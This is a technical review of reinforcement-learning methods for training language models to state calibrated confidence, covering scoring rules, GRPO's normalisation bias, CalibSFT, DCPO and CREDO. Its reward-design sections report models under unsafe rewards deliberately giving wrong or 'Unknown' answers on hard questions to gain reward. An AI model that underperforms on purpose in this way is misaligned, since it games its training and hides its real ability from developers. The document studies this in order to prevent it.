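The trouble comes from letting the model choose the event on which its confidence is scored. If it gives a nonsensical answer, the event "my answer is right" becomes easy to predict. An earlier use of the log score in reinforcement learning avoided this by scoring forecasts about the correct answer itself. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, wanted a model to write paragraphs in which each claim carries a suitable degree of confidence, such as "I estimate a 30% chance that...". They trained Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, in two stages:

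1. The model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic. A second model summarized them, stating more confidence in claims that appeared more often, and the researchers trained Llama to write such summaries directly.
2. Llama then wrote new paragraphs, and a simulated reader used each one to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related trivia question. The main part of the reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer.

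Suppose Llama's knowledge supports a 60% chance of one answer and a 40% chance of another. A paragraph that conveys these chances gets an average log score of 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4, or −0.67. A paragraph that makes the reader certain of an impossible third answer leaves no probability for the correct one, so its log score is minus infinity. Llama can't avoid this penalty by misleading the reader, because its paragraph doesn't affect which answer is correct.

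Readers of the resulting paragraphs made much better calibrated forecasts than readers of text from a model that Band and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning to be factually correct. Their forecasts were also at least as accurate. This held for human readers on trivia and for simulated readers on science questions, even though all the training questions were trivia. The reinforcement learning stage improved both calibration and accuracy over the first stage alone.

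### Conditions for a safe reward

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards give a model no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. They considered any reward that equals f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. RLCR uses f(q) = 1 − (1 − q)² and g(q) = −q².

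For accurate confidence to pay best, the expected reward p f(q) + (1 − p) g(q) must peak at q = p for every p. Its slope in q must be zero there, which requires the slopes of f and g to have the form

f′(q) = (1 − q) v(q) and g′(q) = −q v(q)

for some function v. The slope of the expected reward is then

p(1 − q) v(q) − (1 − p) q v(q) = (p − q) v(q).

If v is positive everywhere, raising the stated confidence q increases the expected reward while q is below p and decreases it once q is above p, so the expected reward is highest only at q = p. For RLCR, v is always 2. For a correctness-only reward, v is always 0, so every stated confidence earns the same expected reward.

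Effort must pay as well. With accurate confidence, the expected reward is W(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p). Its slope is

W′(p) = f(p) − g(p) + [p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p)] = f(p) − g(p),

because the bracket is zero when accurate confidence pays best. A better chance of being right therefore never lowers the reward as long as a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one with the same stated confidence. Since f never falls and g never rises as q increases, the gap between them is smallest near q = 0. It is enough to check that f is at least as large as g there.

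A developer can give the squared error a weight of at most 1, the value that RLCR uses, without rewarding some wrong answers more than right ones. With weight k, a right answer given with zero confidence earns 1 − k, and a wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. At k = 2, the right answer therefore earns −1, less than the wrong one.

The log score fails this test at any weight, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. With a small weight, though, the problem affects only answers that are almost certainly wrong. At weight k, raising p, the chance of being right, lowers the reward only when p is below 1/(1 + e^(1/k)). That threshold is 27% for a weight of 1 and 0.5% for a weight of 0.19. Tan and colleagues did not let their models state a confidence below about 0.5%, so at the smaller weight the models could not gain reward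 by choosing answers less likely to be right.

Unsafe rewards can lead a model to give up on some questions and not others. W(p) curves upward, so any mixture of real attempts and deliberate errors earns less than the better one alone. With a weight of 2 on the squared error, an answer certain to be wrong earns more than a real attempt only when p is below 50%. A model could therefore keep improving on easy questions while abandoning hard ones. Tan and colleagues warn that developers may miss this if overall accuracy rises during training.

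### A link to abstention thresholds

The safe rewards turn out to be closely related to the error penalties that Kalai and colleagues discuss. A stated confidence of q can stand for a whole set of decisions: answer if the threshold t is below q, and abstain if it is above. The model can then receive its total score over all thresholds, with a weight w(t) for each. A right answer earns 1 at every threshold below q, a wrong one costs t/(1 − t) at each of them, and thresholds above q contribute nothing. The totals are

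f(q) = ∫₀^q w(t) dt and g(q) = −∫₀^q w(t) t/(1 − t) dt.

Building on earlier proposals of this kind, Tan and colleagues prove that every such reward is safe if the weights are continuous, never negative and have a finite total up to any q below 1. They also prove that every safe reward has this form, except that it may add a constant bonus for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong ones.

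RLCR corresponds to the weights w(t) = 2(1 − t), because the first integral is then 2q − q², which equals 1 − (1 − q)², and the second is −q². These weights emphasize low thresholds, where the penalty for a wrong answer is small. Equal weights for all thresholds give f(q) = q and g(q) = q + ln(1 − q), which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. The hybrid penalizes confident errors much more heavily. For a wrong answer given with 99% confidence, the penalty is 3.6 under the hybrid and 0.98 under RLCR.

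### How models responded in training

Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, with 13 rewards. The table shows accuracy for some of these rewards on three datasets: HotpotQA with two of the supplied paragraphs removed at random, and two collections of math problems, DeepMath-103K and BigMath.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
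|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| Squared error with weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Log score with weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Log score with weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% | 31.4% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

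RLCR reduced accuracy little or not at all, while the unsafe rewards sometimes made it collapse. On HotpotQA, doubling the weight on the squared error cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This is what we would expect if the model gave up on the questions it was least likely to get right. Near the end of training, models under unsafe rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The log score reduced accuracy more than the doubled squared error did, which is consistent with its higher threshold for giving up (65% rather than 50%).

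The theory is better at predicting when a model has an incentive to give up than whether it will do so. On hard BigMath problems, where the model was right about a third of the time, a weight of 2 should have created that incentive, yet accuracy barely changed. On DeepMath, the same reward led to complete collapse. Tan and colleagues leave open why the outcomes differed. One possibility is that a model has to produce some low-confidence wrong answers by chance before training can reinforce them.

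Safe rewards can also reduce accuracy. A model trained with the Brier-log hybrid reached 33.1% accuracy on easy DeepMath problems, 20 points below one trained with the correctness-only reward, although the hybrid gave it no incentive to answer wrongly. This may be partly because the hybrid gives a weaker incentive to improve. Raising p, the probability of a correct answer, from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.50 to the expected reward with correctness-only training, 0.25 with RLCR and 0.15 with the hybrid.

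### Leanings toward over- and underconfidence

All safe rewards with a positive v have the same best report, q = p, but they differ in what they charge for missing it. Under RLCR the cost is (q − p)², so overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size cost the same. Other rewards charge more for one than for the other. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected losses are:

| Reward | Loss from stating 80% | Loss from stating 40% |
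|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.077 | 0.038 |

Tan and colleagues designed the Overconfidence-1000 reward to be slightly more lenient toward overconfidence, but it penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence so lightly that it is close to a correctness-only reward. In this example, the hybrid reward penalizes overconfidence twice as much as underconfidence, so a model that is unsure of its own accuracy does better to state a lower confidence.

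The trained models' confidence generally matched the incentives each reward created. On BigMath, the correctness-only reward produced the most overconfident model, followed by Overconfidence-1000, while the models trained with RLCR and the hybrid were well calibrated. The trend was similar on the other datasets and for two other small models, Qwen 3 and Gemma 4. The exception was Qwen 3 on DeepMath, where many answers were counted as wrong because their format was invalid.

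A developer could use such a leaning deliberately, for example to make a medical model more cautious. But the leaning exists only because training is not optimal. A model that had fully learned its chance of being right would state q = p under any of the safe rewards that penalize miscalibration.

### What the guarantee covers

The proofs identify the best report for each question, given the model's chance of answering it correctly. Training maximizes the average reward over a particular set of questions, which for RLCR is

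Σ P_train(x) × [p(x)² − (q(x) − p(x))²],

where p(x) is the model's chance of answering question x correctly and q(x) is the confidence it states. A model that can set its confidence separately for each question can bring every squared difference to zero, whatever the mixture of questions.

A model that cannot tell easy questions from hard ones does best by giving them all the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy on the training questions. That confidence depends on the proportion of easy questions in training, as it does under a supervised loss.

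Questions outside the training set do not appear in the sum. Two models trained on trivia could both earn the highest possible reward, even if one was calibrated on legal questions and the other claimed 99% confidence in every legal answer. The reward does not favor either model, so calibration on new kinds of questions depends on what the model learned about judging its trivia answers and whether that also applies to the new questions.

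## How the training algorithm and the starting model distort confidence

A proper scoring rule gives accurate confidence the highest expected reward, but the training algorithm still has to move the model toward it. The algorithm estimates each step from a few sampled answers and may rescale their rewards, which can change the confidence it reinforces. It also learns only from the confidence levels the model states, so it learns little from a starting model that nearly always reports certainty. Either problem can leave a model badly calibrated even when the reward is a proper scoring rule.

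### GRPO's update

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for training language models on checkable questions. The model writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16, and each answer i receives a reward r_i. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The update makes tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and tokens in answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage. If six of eight answers are right under a correctness-only reward, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The advantage is then 0.58 for each right answer and −1.73 for each wrong one.

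Subtracting the mean doesn't change the direction of the average update. With a group of G answers, it only multiplies that update by 1 − 1/G. Two other common algorithms, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), also subtract an estimate of the expected reward. PPO trains a second model to predict it, and RLOO uses the average reward of the other answers in the group. Neither divides by the standard deviation. GRPO's division keeps updates similar in size across questions with different ranges of rewards, but it can also change which answer the update favours.

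### Why the division causes overconfidence

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half of the forecasts in a group give it a probability of 0.7 and half give it 0.9. Each forecast's reward is minus its squared error. All the forecasts are for the same event, so every reward depends on the same outcome.

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.9 | Advantage of 0.9, mean subtracted | Advantage of 0.9 after division |
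|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +1 |
| Event does not happen | 30% | −0.49 | −0.81 | −0.16 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.02 | +0.4 |

Without dividing by the standard deviation, the overconfident forecast of 0.9 has a negative average advantage, so training moves the model toward 0.7. With the division, its average advantage is positive. The 0.9 forecast scores slightly better when the event happens and much worse when it doesn't, but the division makes the gain and the loss the same size. Only the frequency of each outcome then matters, and the event happens 70% of the time. A forecast of 0.99 would have the same advantage over 0.9, so training keeps pushing the model toward 1.

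Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derived an approximate formula for this bias. Let r(q, 1) be the reward for forecasting q when the event happens, and let μ₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation of the model's rewards in that case. With r(q, 0), μ₀ and σ₀ defined in the same way for when it does not happen, the average advantage is roughly

p × (r(q, 1) − μ₁) / σ₁ + (1 − p) × (r(q, 0) − μ₀) / σ₀.

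The true advantage is the same expression without σ₁ and σ₀. If the model's forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two standard deviations are equal and there is almost no bias. Once most forecasts lie above 0.5, σ₀ is larger than σ₁, so dividing by them shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for it. The forecasts then rise, which makes the two standard deviations even more unequal.

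Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on synthetic data. They assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen probability of a "yes" answer. The model was a table that learned which of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, to output for each category. The reward was the log score.

In the second test, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, predicted the results of real biological experiments. Each experiment used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down one gene in human cells. The model had to give the probability that turning down that gene would strongly affect a group of other genes. The sample contained equal numbers of positive and negative results. The test covered genes whose experiments were not in the training data.

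| Algorithm | Synthetic data: ECE | Synthetic data: AUROC | Gene experiments: ECE | Gene experiments: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the synthetic data, the model trained with standard GRPO learned to state 0.99 for every category with a true probability above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below it. The likelier answer was right about 75% of the time on average, so stating 99% confidence produced a calibration error of about 24 percentage points. Discrimination also suffered, because a category with a probability of 0.55 got the same forecast as one with 0.95. Accuracy was the same for all four algorithms, about 75% on the synthetic data and 67 to 68% on the gene experiments, so a developer who tracked only accuracy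 would have missed the problem.

The comparison on gene experiments may overstate how much GRPO would distort confidence in practice. For the other three algorithms, Bereket and Leskovec chose the version of the model with the best reward on validation data. They evaluated GRPO at the same late point in training, although its validation reward had started falling early on. Stopping when GRPO's validation reward was highest would probably have produced a smaller error.

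### Forecasts with several outcomes

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with any number of possible outcomes. Let q(k) be the true probability of outcome k given the evidence the model has found, and let σ_k be the standard deviation of the model's scores when k happens. They prove that, for large groups, dividing by the standard deviation moves the model toward a different set of probabilities:

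q̃(k) = [q(k) / (σ_k + ε)] / Σ_j [q(j) / (σ_j + ε)],

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. These probabilities equal the true ones only if every outcome has the same σ.

Suppose two outcomes have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3. If we ignore ε, dividing each probability by its standard deviation gives 7 and 1. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.875 and 0.125, so the update pulls an accurate forecast toward overconfidence.

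If the standard deviations were swapped, the same calculation would give 0.44 and 0.56, making the less likely outcome look more likely, so the distortion doesn't always produce overconfidence. Ye and colleagues show that it never flattens the forecast if more likely outcomes have smaller standard deviations, as they do once a binary forecaster's reports cluster on the more likely side. The formula describes a single update. The standard deviations change as the model learns, so the probabilities it is pulled toward change too.

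They also trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to forecast real events with and without the division. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 2. With a Brier reward, the model scored 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. With a log reward, the scores were 0.779 and 0.687. The model had scored 0.731 before this training, so training with the division made its forecasts worse.

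Part of the gap under the Brier reward came from formatting. Of 3,188 forecasts, the model trained with the division produced 121 invalid ones and the other model produced 3, and each invalid forecast received the worst possible score. But the division also worsened scores on the questions where both models gave valid forecasts. Accuracy did not differ significantly under either reward, and the division mostly hurt calibration rather than the model's ability to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

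### Groups of the model's own answers

When a model rates its own answers, a group usually contains both right and wrong ones, and GRPO divides all their rewards by the same standard deviation. This should make the bias smaller, but it can return on easy questions. If a model has a 90% chance of being right, 43% of eight-answer groups will contain only right answers. The rewards in those groups differ only because of the stated confidences, and dividing by that small spread magnifies the push toward higher confidence.

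Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained several models with a recipe that discards groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong. Discarding these groups removes the magnified push, but it also selects the training data by outcome. In the example, only 82% of the answers in the remaining groups are right, so a stated confidence of 82%, instead of 90%, would score best under a proper scoring rule.

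### Starting from a model that is nearly always sure

The main finding of Wang and colleagues is that three open models usually stated high confidence before reinforcement learning began, even when their answers were wrong. The models answered mathematics problems ten times each. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and most were at a few high values. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, solved only 61% of similar problems.

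Reinforcement learning can correct such habits only slowly, because it is on-policy: it learns from what the model itself currently produces. Suppose a model can state the confidences c_1 to c_K. Let π_i be the probability that it states c_i, u_i the expected reward for doing so, and J the average expected reward over all its statements. The model converts a raw score for each confidence into these probabilities. Wang and colleagues show that the slope of J in the score of c_i is

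π_i × (u_i − J).

A confidence that the model rarely states therefore gets only a small update, even if it would earn a much higher reward.

For example, suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states a confidence of 0.9 in 98% of cases and 0.3 in the other 2%. Under the squared error, the expected reward is −0.57 for stating 0.9 and −0.21 for stating 0.3. The slope for 0.3 is 0.02 × 0.353, or 0.007. If the model stated each value half the time, the slope would be 0.09, about 13 times as large. At 2%, there is also an 85% chance that none of eight sampled answers states 0.3, in which case the group contains no evidence that 0.3 would earn more.

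The slope grows as the better confidence becomes more common, so enough training could still correct the model. That didn't happen during the runs in which Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with RLCR, which rewards both correctness and calibration. ECE fell during training, but the model kept using a few high confidence values. It could lower its average confidence by shifting between those values without learning which answers were wrong.

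The trained model's confidence therefore varied too little with difficulty. Its accuracy was 90.8% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 51.8% on MinervaMath, a harder set. Accuracy fell by 39.1 percentage points, but mean confidence fell by only 9.7%.

### Widening the range of confidence before reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues propose a supervised stage, CalibSFT, that teaches the model to use the whole scale before reinforcement learning begins. It has four steps:

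1. The model answers each training question 50 times, and a verifier checks the answers.
2. Each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own result, coded 1 if right and 0 if wrong.
3. The researchers draw the same number of answers for each target value, from 0.00 to 1.00.
4. The model learns to state the target confidence after every answer, but it learns to imitate the reasoning only from right answers.

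If a model solves a problem 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.8 and its wrong ones a target of 0.3. The average target is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, which matches the success rate, while the different targets train the model to separate right answers from wrong ones.

The third step, balancing, makes the sample unrepresentative on purpose. Before balancing, 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, because the model solved many problems every time or never. Training on the unbalanced sample would have produced another model that used only a few values. In a direct comparison, balancing raised the effective number of values in use from about 3 to 30. This count gives little weight to rare values.

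The table shows averages over eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions, such as trivia and reading comprehension. All the training questions were mathematics problems.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Other questions: ECE | Other questions: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Correctness-only reward | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
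| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination on its own. Applying CalibSFT before RLCR improved both further, on mathematics and on other questions, so the narrow range of starting confidences had limited RLCR's benefit without preventing it. CalibSFT brought the same improvements to the four other confidence-training methods that Wang and colleagues tried. Average accuracy across the five methods rose by 1.2 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on other questions. On Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, adding CalibSFT to RLCR reduced average ECE over six test sets from 0.234 to 0.125.

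The model trained with CalibSFT and RLCR was still poorly calibrated on factual questions. On PopQA, a set of trivia questions often about obscure subjects, it answered 21% correctly and had an ECE of 0.322.

Outside mathematics, CalibSFT on its own improved ECE from 0.469 to 0.255 but worsened AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612, which means the model became worse at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to supervised training, which they say generalized only to a limited extent because the model learned confidence patterns that fitted mathematics. They believe reinforcement learning then restored the ranking ability by rewarding it directly. They did not test this explanation separately.

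The balanced sample probably explains how calibration could improve while the ranking got worse. The sample's targets average about 0.5, and the model was right on 46% of the other questions. Moving the model's confidence toward the middle of the scale would therefore reduce ECE even if the model learned nothing about which answers were right.

Results on easy and hard questions fit this account. After CalibSFT alone, ECE was 0.257 on PopQA, where the model was right 21% of the time, and 0.306 on GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset, where it was right 95% of the time. The GSM8K error must be mainly underconfidence, because at that accuracy the model can be overconfident by at most 5 points on average. RLCR then cut the GSM8K error to 0.028, so reinforcement learning corrected most of the error that the unrepresentative sample had probably caused.

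### Separate updates for reasoning and confidence

RLCR gives each response a single reward, which affects both the reasoning tokens and the confidence tokens. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that improving accuracy and improving calibration can conflict. Their proof assigns a fixed confidence to each answer a model might give and treats the model's confidence on the question as an average over those answers. Confident answers are more often right, so an update that raises accuracy makes the model give them more often. But if the model is already overconfident, an update that improves calibration makes it give them less often.

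The conflict depends on the assumption that each answer has a fixed confidence. But a model that writes out its confidence can give the same answer with lower confidence. Even if individual updates conflict, the RLCR reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right, stated with its true probability.

The remedy, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), rewards reasoning tokens and confidence tokens separately. The reasoning tokens receive only the reward for correctness. The confidence tokens receive a penalty equal to the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target combines whether the answer is right with the share of right answers in its group.

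Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on five sets of competition problems. Average accuracy was 60.8% with DCPO, 60.4% with ordinary GRPO and 56.5% with RLCR. ECE fell from 0.435 in the untrained model to 0.128 with DCPO and 0.139 with RLCR, so DCPO's main advantage over RLCR was accuracy. Without the separation, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258.

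Other groups' comparisons support DCPO less consistently. Wang and colleagues found that RLCR was slightly more accurate than DCPO on mathematics (65.3% against 64.7%), but DCPO was better calibrated. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), DCPO was more accurate (72.2% against 68.2%), but RLCR was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.159 against 0.217.

DCPO's use of absolute error may contribute to its calibration problems. Suppose a model is right on 70% of its answers to a question but can't tell which ones. If the target gives equal weight to the answer's result and the group's accuracy, it is 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. The model then minimises its average absolute error by reporting the median target, 0.85, which is overconfident. With squared error, it would do best to report the mean target, 0.7, which matches its accuracy. The proof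 by Ma and colleagues that the best confidence is calibrated assumes a proper scoring rule, and absolute error isn't one.

### Computing confidence instead of sampling it

Fan and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to having the model write its confidence as a number. A small change in the model's parameters changes the probability of writing "0.9" but not the number itself, so the algorithm can't directly calculate how to move a stated confidence toward its target. It has to try different numbers and compare their rewards, which works poorly if the model writes only a few different ones.

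Random variation in the written number also adds to its error. If the number has mean m and variance v for a given answer, and the target is t, its expected squared error is

(m − t)² + v.

The model can remove the second term by always writing the same number after the same answer. It could still write different numbers after different answers, but the models that Fan and colleagues tested used only a handful of numbers and often gave right and wrong answers the same one.

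Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H for high and L for low. After the answer, it computes the confidence from the probabilities that the model gives to these tokens:

confidence = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L)).

This number changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so training can reduce its squared error directly, as in supervised learning. The target again mixes the answer's own result with the group's accuracy. Reinforcement learning still trains the answer, giving more weight to answers whose results differ most from the model's confidence, such as confident mistakes.

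In a run on Qwen3-8B with one random seed, CREDO had an ECE of 0.094 on mathematics and 0.052 on programming, compared with RLCR's averages over three runs of 0.159 and 0.075. CREDO was also the most accurate method in both domains. It remained better calibrated than RLCR and DCPO on questions absent from training. When models trained on programming were tested on mathematics, average ECE was 0.117 for CREDO, 0.170 for RLCR and 0.205 for DCPO.

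To separate the effect of sampling from the effect of training, Fan and colleagues replaced the number written by models trained with the other methods with an average over the numbers each model might have written. Averaging raised AUROC in every comparison, for example from 0.775 to 0.864 for GRPO on mathematics, so the models' probabilities contained information that a single written number lost. But averaging did not close the gap in calibration.

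The finer scale also helps a user who wants only answers above a chosen confidence level. On programming problems, CREDO offered 932 usable thresholds, compared with 12 for RLCR and 10 for DCPO. However, using CREDO requires access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial systems hide.

CREDO's results suggest that accurate confidence can be learned without a reward. CREDO fits confidence by ordinary regression to answers the model has just produced, so the training data reflects the model's current ability. Using current answers seems to matter. When Ma and colleagues trained DCPO without them, its ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.223 and its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 56.3%.

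## Which dependences on data reinforcement learning removes and which remain

Even with a proper scoring rule, an unbiased algorithm and a starting model that uses the whole confidence scale, the confidence of a model trained by reinforcement learning still depends on data. Some of that data differs from the data that a model trained to imitate depends on.

| Where data enters | Imitation | Reinforcement learning with a calibration reward |
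|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Supplies the model's initial knowledge | Same |
| Example answers | People or other models write them | The model writes its own, and a verifier checks them |
| Statements of confidence | Reflect what their authors knew | The model makes its own, and the reward compares them with its results |
| Training questions | Developers choose them | Same |
| Kinds of questions | Any that someone can answer | Only those with checkable answers |
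| Base rates | Come from the sample | Same |

### The model's own attempts and the verifier

A model trained to imitate biographers states birthdays as confidently as they do. Under a calibration reward, the model produces its own guesses, and confident wrong guesses lower the reward. Its confidence then depends on what it has learned rather than on what the biographers knew.

This data must include wrong attempts. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence using only its right answers, it used a narrower range of confidence values and was less well calibrated. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, found a similar effect in a small model that sorts bank customers' messages by picking from ten listed options. The data consisted of 5,000 of the model's earlier choices, each marked right or wrong. Training on only the right choices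 gave 90.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.078, while training on all of them with a Brier loss gave 93.1% and 0.025.

A verifier removes the need for worked solutions, but it usually still needs an answer key, and it makes errors of its own. If an answer is right with probability p, and the verifier rejects a share m of right answers and accepts a share a of wrong ones, it accepts the answer with probability

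p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a.

Under a proper scoring rule, the model scores best on average by stating the probability that the verifier will mark its answer correct, so it becomes calibrated to the verifier rather than to the truth. When Yuan reversed a random 20% of the recorded outcomes, the model's average confidence was 0.743, although about 91% of its choices were right. With that many outcomes reversed, the expected share of choices recorded as right is 0.744.

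Verifier errors can also vary between groups of questions. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) explains that an exact-match verifier can reject right answers at different rates in different languages. Suppose it rejects 5% of right answers in English and 30% in Japanese, and never accepts a wrong one. A model that is right 80% of the time in both languages will learn to state 76% confidence in English and 56% in Japanese. A developer who measures calibration with the same verifier will not see the error.

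### The condition for transfer

The expected reward is an average over the training questions, so it contains no information about how often the model is right elsewhere. What the model can learn is how often it is right when its internal state looks a certain way. Call the part of that state that it uses to set its confidence the signal s, and let R be 1 if its answer is right. The best confidence to state under any strictly proper scoring rule is P_train(R = 1 | s). This confidence will be calibrated in a new domain if, for every signal that occurs there,

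P_new(R = 1 | s) = P_train(R = 1 | s).

This is the invariance that Wald and colleagues require between hospitals, applied to a model's own answers. Suppose that in training the model is right 90% of the time when the signal is strong and 40% of the time when it is weak. The model learns to state confidences of 0.9 and 0.4. The table shows what happens in three new domains.

| Domain | Share of strong signals | Right when strong | Right when weak | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
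|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| More weak signals | 20% | 90% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Less reliable strong signals | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% | 65% | 0.15 |
| Base-rate shift | 31% | 68% | 13% | 30% | 55% | 0.25 |

In the domain with more weak signals, the model is less accurate but remains calibrated, because it states low confidence more often. In the domain with less reliable strong signals, accuracy falls by the same amount, but the model is overconfident by 0.3 whenever it states 0.9. Changing the reward would not help, because strong signals are still right 90% of the time in the cases that the reward scores. *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (2026) shows that, for any such mismatch, even a perfect fit to the old domain adds the average squared difference between the old and new rates to the Brier score. Here the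 rates differ by 0.3 in half the cases, which adds 0.3²/2, or 0.045.

In the last row, right and wrong answers each produce strong signals at the same rate as in training, but the model is wrong more often. Although its AUROC is unchanged, its confidence is too high for both strong and weak signals, because a larger share of the answers behind each signal is now wrong. Good discrimination in a new domain is therefore not enough to keep a model calibrated there.

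The condition can plausibly fail. Wald and colleagues assume that the environment has no direct effect on the outcome, because otherwise the relation between features and outcomes in a new environment could be anything. But the kind of question can directly affect whether a model's own answer is correct. For example, on the trick question about a singer called Elvis, a model may recall "Presley" strongly although the answer is "Perkins".

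Researchers have looked for shared signals by training probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports on probes trained to recognize correct answers on TruthfulQA. Across eight models, their AUROC on three other datasets ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. On HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, it was below chance, between 0.18 and 0.47. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the activations did contain the information, but in a different form.

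Other results are more favourable, at least for some models. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes on a Llama model beat a baseline of always guessing the more common outcome by 18.9 percentage points on their training dataset and by 15.2 points on others. Probes on Gemma and Qwen models did worse than that baseline on a new dataset. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to separate states classed as "recovering" from failed ones in 25 reasoning tasks. Probes from one task scored above chance on another in 587 of 600 pairings. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.71 between tasks of the same type and 0.65 between tasks of different types.

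Transfer can also work in only one direction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes probes that predict how a model verifies its answers. A probe trained on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another had an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia, but a probe trained on trivia had only 0.587 on the sentence task.

These experiments test discrimination, which the transfer condition requires if the model is to keep its ability to rank answers. They do not test whether a given signal corresponds to the same accuracy on all kinds of questions. They may also understate what a model can do, since a whole network can combine signals that a simple probe misses. Still, they make it unlikely that every model has a single internal signal of correctness that works on all questions.

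### Selection by difficulty and checkability

Even among questions they can check, developers rarely train on a random sample. According to *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026), they routinely discard tasks that a model always or never solves. A model learns nothing from these tasks if the reward depends only on correctness, because every attempt earns the same reward. But they are useful with a calibration reward, because attempts that state different confidences earn different rewards. They would also be the best tasks for training a model to recognize when it should be almost certain.

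Damani and colleagues selected 15,000 mathematics problems from more than 250,000. To get a suitable range of difficulty, they kept problems that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved at most 70% of the time. This selection is harmless if the trained model can recognize how hard each problem is, but otherwise it changes how often a given signal in the model accompanies a correct answer.

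For example, suppose 80% of the problems that give a model a strong signal are easy, and the model gets 95% of them right. The other 20% contain a trap, and it gets half of those right. Its accuracy on problems with a strong signal is then 86%. If a filter removes three quarters of the easy problems and none of the others, the two kinds become equally common, and that accuracy falls to 72.5%. A model trained on the filtered problems would be underconfident by 13.5 points on problems with a strong signal in the original collection.

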